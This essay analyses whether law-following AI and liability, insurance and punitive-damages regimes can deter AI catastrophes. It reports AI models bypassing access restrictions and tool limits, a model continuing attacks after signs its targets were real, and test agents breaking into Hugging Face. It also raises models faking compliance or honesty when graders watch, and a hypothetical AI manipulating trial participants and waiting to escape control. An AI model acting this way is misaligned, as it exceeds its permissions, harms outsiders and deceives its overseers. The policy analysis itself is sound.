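Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases. Claude models worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on the tool they use to fetch web pages. Bypassing the tool's limits is close to a loophole in Bengio's sense, since the models used a permitted tool in a way its limits should have prevented. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact.

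The earlier break-ins by Anthropic's own models were more serious. Anthropic reports that the models never tried to hide what they had done, pursued nothing beyond the exercises they had been given, and in some cases tried to stop the task. When researchers edited the record of one incident to add stronger signs that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 recognised that real harm was now more likely but still attacked the targets, so it again seems to have given the danger too little weight.

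### Can the law close its own loopholes?

A lawyer may object that the law binds the company whatever its AI intends, and that judges look beyond a law's wording even outside negligence law. For example, many tax systems let a court disregard an arrangement whose only purpose is to avoid tax, so the firm with thousands of tiny companies would probably lose.

This answer works well where somebody discovers the scheme and money can repair the damage. The firm would pay the tax with penalties and watch its agent more closely. But an agent that weighs only the final bill would look for schemes that no court is likely to hear about. Legal responsibility also gives a company a reason to control its AI without giving it a method. OpenAI, for example, had plenty of reason to keep its agents out of Hugging Face. *Superintelligence and Law* argues that sanctions alone would "surely fail" against the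 AI seeking maximum legal profit. The alternative, which the article calls "a tall order", is an AI that regards itself as bound by the law.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want developers to try something like this by designing AI agents to obey human laws. An earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*, defines a law-following AI as one that rigorously complies with a defined set of laws, as if it were a human subject to them, and interprets them as lawyers would. An AI intrinsically motivated to obey would do so even when its owner wanted otherwise. In Bengio's terms, S would become the law as a fair court would read it, and would take priority over G. However low its target, the tax agent would refuse to split up the firm and would report that it had missed the target.

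Legal methods may help with honest ambiguity too. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports promising early results from giving models interpretive strategies based on those courts use, and from revising rules until models apply them more consistently. But an AI can follow the law and still cause harms that the law doesn't forbid. Legislatures have had no reason to forbid harms that only an ASI could cause, and interpreting old statutes by their purpose will cover only some of those harms.

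It is also hard to tell whether such training has worked. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs of the tests by Li and colleagues, which is the best sign that developers can teach models to respect limits under pressure. But a model that shares its developers' aims will behave the same as one that only seeks the grader's approval, as long as the grader rewards the right thing. Hernandez Delgado (2025) warns in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that a model could likewise fake legal compliance while people are overseeing it. One way to tell the two kinds of model apart is to plant false beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. They found that the honesty of the late version of o3 depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward.

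## Can liability law make companies guard against a catastrophe?

Even if nobody can fully control an AI, victims can sue the company that built it. In September 2026, the Trump administration gave this reply to AI companies that wanted new rules. After Amodei called for a slowdown, David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told the companies to go ahead and slow down but to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability" (quoted in Talking Points Memo, *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*). Sacks also opposed the antitrust exemption that Amodei wanted so that rivals could discuss safety. He wrote that the companies would use it to "form a cartel" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

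Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a similar position about a week later. *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him imagining companies that admit to a 10% chance of extinction and then say, "Take the liability off of our hands." Bessent said the government would not become their "liability shield" and blamed OpenAI's management for the break-in at Hugging Face. However, the exemption Amodei had asked for was from antitrust law and would not have stopped anyone from suing.

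A good argument for the administration's position is that a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to work out the right precautions itself, instead of leaving that to a regulator, and it knows its models better than any official does. Senator Josh Hawley made a political argument at a Senate hearing in May 2023. He said that industries usually capture the agencies that supervise them, and asked why not simply let injured people sue.

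Hawley was questioning Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, who answered that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. Marcus (2026) recalls the exchange in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* and gives Sacks much the same answer. Marcus thinks companies should pay for the damage they cause, but he points out that aviation has both liability and regulation, and he sees no reason for AI to be different.

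Marcus is right that nobody has to choose between an approval regime and product liability, since one replaces the other only if legislators write it that way. Sacks is also less opposed to regulation than the post suggests. According to a Bloomberg report relayed in 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), he would accept some transparency and auditing standards, provided the auditors have no ties to AI companies. The remaining question, whether government should be able to stop a release in advance, depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks says the fear of AI is "becoming a panic". Someone who expects only ordinary accidents can reasonably leave more to the courts.

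### How much a company has to lose

Liability deters by making a company count other people's losses as its own. Suppose a new model has a 0.2% chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, and a $1 billion precaution would cut that chance to 0.1%. The developer has $500 billion in assets and can't pay more than that, whatever a court orders.

| | Expected loss without the precaution | Expected loss with it | Saving |
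|---|---|---|---|
| **Society** | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| **Developer** | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

The precaution is worth ten times its cost when counted across society, but the developer would be spending $1 billion to save $0.5 billion, so it doesn't take the precaution. It would need more than $1 trillion in assets before the precaution paid for itself. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it has too little to pay the damages it could owe. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil points out that once a harm is big enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much bigger it gets. Liability also fails if a catastrophe leaves no one alive to sue.

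*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of this effect. But Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, no longer considers it the AI industry's main problem. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each have paid damages of $20 billion, judging by their finances in mid-2025, although several startups could not. Trout chose $20 billion because it is about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. All of these companies would be judgment-proof against a harm of $10 trillion.

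Trout expects the race for market share and the founders' overconfidence to matter more, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for a major accident. If Trout is right, liability is an even weaker deterrent. Lawsuits add to D, the expected loss that can make a firm in the racing game careful, but they can't cost a firm more than it owns. An overconfident firm will also underestimate D.

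### What a victim has to prove

A developer could afford to pay for most accidents, but the victim would have to win a lawsuit first. Under negligence law, the victim usually has to identify a well-established precaution that the developer neglected and prove that it would have prevented the injury. Weil points out that after a car accident, a court doesn't ask whether the driver needed such a large car or should have made the trip. Similarly, a court probably wouldn't ask whether it was reasonable to release a poorly understood AI at all, which is the question that matters most to Bengio.

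Developers also influence the standard by which courts judge them. Trout notes that reasonable care tends in practice to mean whatever the rest of the industry does, so an industry can limit its liability by keeping its standards low. Strict liability would remove that advantage, and Weil wants courts to apply it to frontier AI. He argues that it would hold developers back only when the expected harm is nearly as large as the benefits, as it should. But that would be true only if developers collected most of the benefits. A company that earns a tenth of what its cure for a disease is worth to the world, and pays for all the harm its AI does, would be too cautious.

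Even under strict liability, a victim must show what caused the harm. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior is fairly optimistic that victims can do this. If a driverless car runs a red light, Lior says, a court can infer fault without examining the software. The inference is harder if a terrorist has combined advice from several models. Weil also describes a company that publishes details of its AI, which help others catch up and push a rival into rushing out a dangerous product. If that product causes an accident, nobody could realistically sue the first company, although it made the accident more likely.

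Judgments also come late. If a case takes ten years and a company discounts future costs by 10% a year, it will treat $1 billion in damages as a cost of about $390 million when it makes its decision. The managers who approved the model may have left before the judgment.

### The law in December 2026

American law still relies mainly on negligence. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Calo thinks negligence suits can still push companies to test better, as they have in computer security. Plaintiffs have also had some success in treating software as a defective product. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* mentions the litigation against Snap over a filter that showed a user's speed and was involved in serious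 car crashes.

Lawsuits against OpenAI will test how far liability extends. By August 2026 the company faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. Florida sued in June and eight other states in October. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have also asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, which could lead to claims under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime law.

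The Hugging Face incident shows a gap in Sacks's proposal, at least if "product liability" has its usual meaning. Product liability covers defective products that a company has put on the market. OpenAI was testing the agents that broke in, and Hugging Face had not bought them, so Hugging Face would probably need a different claim, such as negligence. Trout thinks liability matters most for accidents that hurt outsiders, as this one did, because customers already punish companies whose products hurt them. One of Trout's examples, published seven months before the break-in, is a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

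According to Constantin, new European Union rules that apply from 9 December treat standalone software as a product under strict liability. Victims must still show that the software was defective and caused the harm, though a court can presume this if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The rules compensate only individuals, so they wouldn't help a company like Hugging Face. In general, a developer can also escape liability if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, which is a generous defence for a technology that its makers do not fully understand. Europe also has the AI Act, which lets regulators fine companies, so its approach is closer to Marcus's than to Sacks's.

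Americans disagree about whether to go further. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, describes growing support for strict liability after a series of incidents with AI agents, but warns that it might not work and could hold back open-source AI. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas has argued for a federal moratorium on state liability rules, because differing rules would burden small developers and judges lack technical expertise. LawAI replies that Frazier understates the limits of federal regulation. Federal officials would also need to acquire technical expertise.

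### Damages for near misses

Weil would solve the judgment-proof problem by making developers pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. If an AI does a modest amount of harm in a way that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Weil imagines an AI running a drug trial that can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. A shrewder AI with the same disposition might have behaved well until it had a chance to break free of human control.

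The right amount of punitive damages depends on how common such accidents are. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $100 trillion loss, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. If the model also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the same danger, punitive damages for that accident must be $100 billion for the developer to expect to pay $1 billion. A developer with $500 billion could pay that. But if the chance of a revealing accident is only 1 in 10,000, the damages must be $10 trillion, and the developer is judgment-proof again.

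So the scheme works only if warning accidents are much more common than catastrophes. Weil accepts this, and says that if such accidents turn out to be rare, society may have to consider approval rules like the FDA's, which Bengio wants. The drug-trial example is worrying here because an AI that can bide its time is more dangerous and also gives fewer warnings.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could run such a scheme. They would struggle to tell which accidents point to a catastrophe, and their estimates of the risk would vary widely. Developers might then find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Trout also thinks the awards might violate the constitutional right to due process. This objection is serious, because in 2003 the US Supreme Court said punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be acceptable. If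 the victims of the drug trial received $50 million, a $100 billion award would be 2,000 times as much.

### Paying in advance

Trout proposes charging developers before anything goes wrong. Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to buy an indemnity from the government and pay a fee for each training run. Officials would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely it was in a regular survey. For a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $100 trillion loss, the fee would be $1 billion. A developer that convinced the experts it had halved the risk would save $500 million. The fees would fund public purposes such as safety research.

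This works even for extinction, because the developer pays while everyone is still alive. Trout admits that the government couldn't compensate anyone afterwards, so for the worst risks the fee is a tax. The weak point is the estimate of the danger. Developers would want to understate it, so independent experts would far outnumber them in the survey, and respondents would earn more for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted. In theory, this makes honest answers more profitable as long as most other respondents are honest. But with no past AI catastrophes to learn from, even honest experts could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

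*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes rules modeled on those for nuclear power, for disasters that private insurers could cover. The developer alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Weil objects that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps what a company pays, and that a legal cap could be set higher. Trout also suspects that the most successful developers will be those that most underestimate the risks. Their insurance premiums would reflect somebody else's estimate, which partly answers Bengio's worry about self-persuasion.

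Insurance would barely change this calculation, though. With $20 billion of cover on top of its $500 billion in assets, the developer that declined the $1 billion precaution would gain $0.52 billion from it rather than $0.5 billion, which is still less than the precaution costs. Compulsory insurance is therefore worth having mainly if insurers make companies safer by supervising them.

Scholars dispute whether insurers make companies more careful. Insured companies have less reason to be careful, and Trout's 2025 article cites insurers that set prices too low to win customers or that encouraged box-ticking. But American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars withstand crashes. The specialist insurer of American nuclear plants employs engineers to inspect them and bases its premiums partly on what they find. The nuclear industry also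 has its own inspection body. When a power company ignored its warnings, the body passed them to the company's board and the federal regulator, which led to the chief executive's firing. Passing on the warnings presumably worked better because there was a regulator to receive them.

Trout concludes that compulsory insurance would help with AI only if lawmakers designed it narrowly. It should apply to a few frontier developers and require perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for specific catastrophes, including the failures of critical infrastructure that insurers normally exclude. A developer could not use an insurer it alone owned. Trout would prefer all the developers to own one insurer jointly, so that each had a stake in the others' safety.

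Shared residual liability, which Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed in 2025, would give companies a much bigger stake in preventing a catastrophe. If one frontier developer could not pay for all the damage it caused, the others would have to pay the rest. With five developers worth $500 billion each, the $1 billion precaution would save the developer taking it $0.5 billion and the other four a total of $2 billion, so the other four would gain by pressing for it or paying for it. They would have to inspect one another's work and agree on standards, which Sacks might call a cartel too. Even together, the five could pay only a quarter of a $10 trillion loss.

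### Bengio on liability and insurance

Bengio endorsed liability before his 2024 essay. In October 2023, in the first version of their joint paper on managing AI risks, he, Hinton and colleagues asked governments to hold frontier developers legally accountable for harms they could reasonably foresee and prevent. This standard is close to negligence and much milder than what Weil wants. In the Financial Times in November 2025, Bengio called compulsory insurance modelled on the nuclear industry's "an option worth considering".

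Neither statement conflicts with the essay, which argues against the view that *existing* laws are enough. Compulsory insurance would need a new law, and it would give someone other than the developer a part in judging the risk. It fits less well with his proposal to the Senate forum that developers prove safety first, because an insured developer may go ahead with a dangerous system if it can afford the premium. But nuclear operators need a licence as well as insurance, so someone who takes nuclear power as the model can still support requiring approval.

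In practice, the two could be nearly the same rule. Trout expects private insurers to stop offering this kind of cover much beyond $500 million. If the law required more and the government did not provide the rest, a developer could not train its most capable models until it had persuaded an insurer that they were safe enough.
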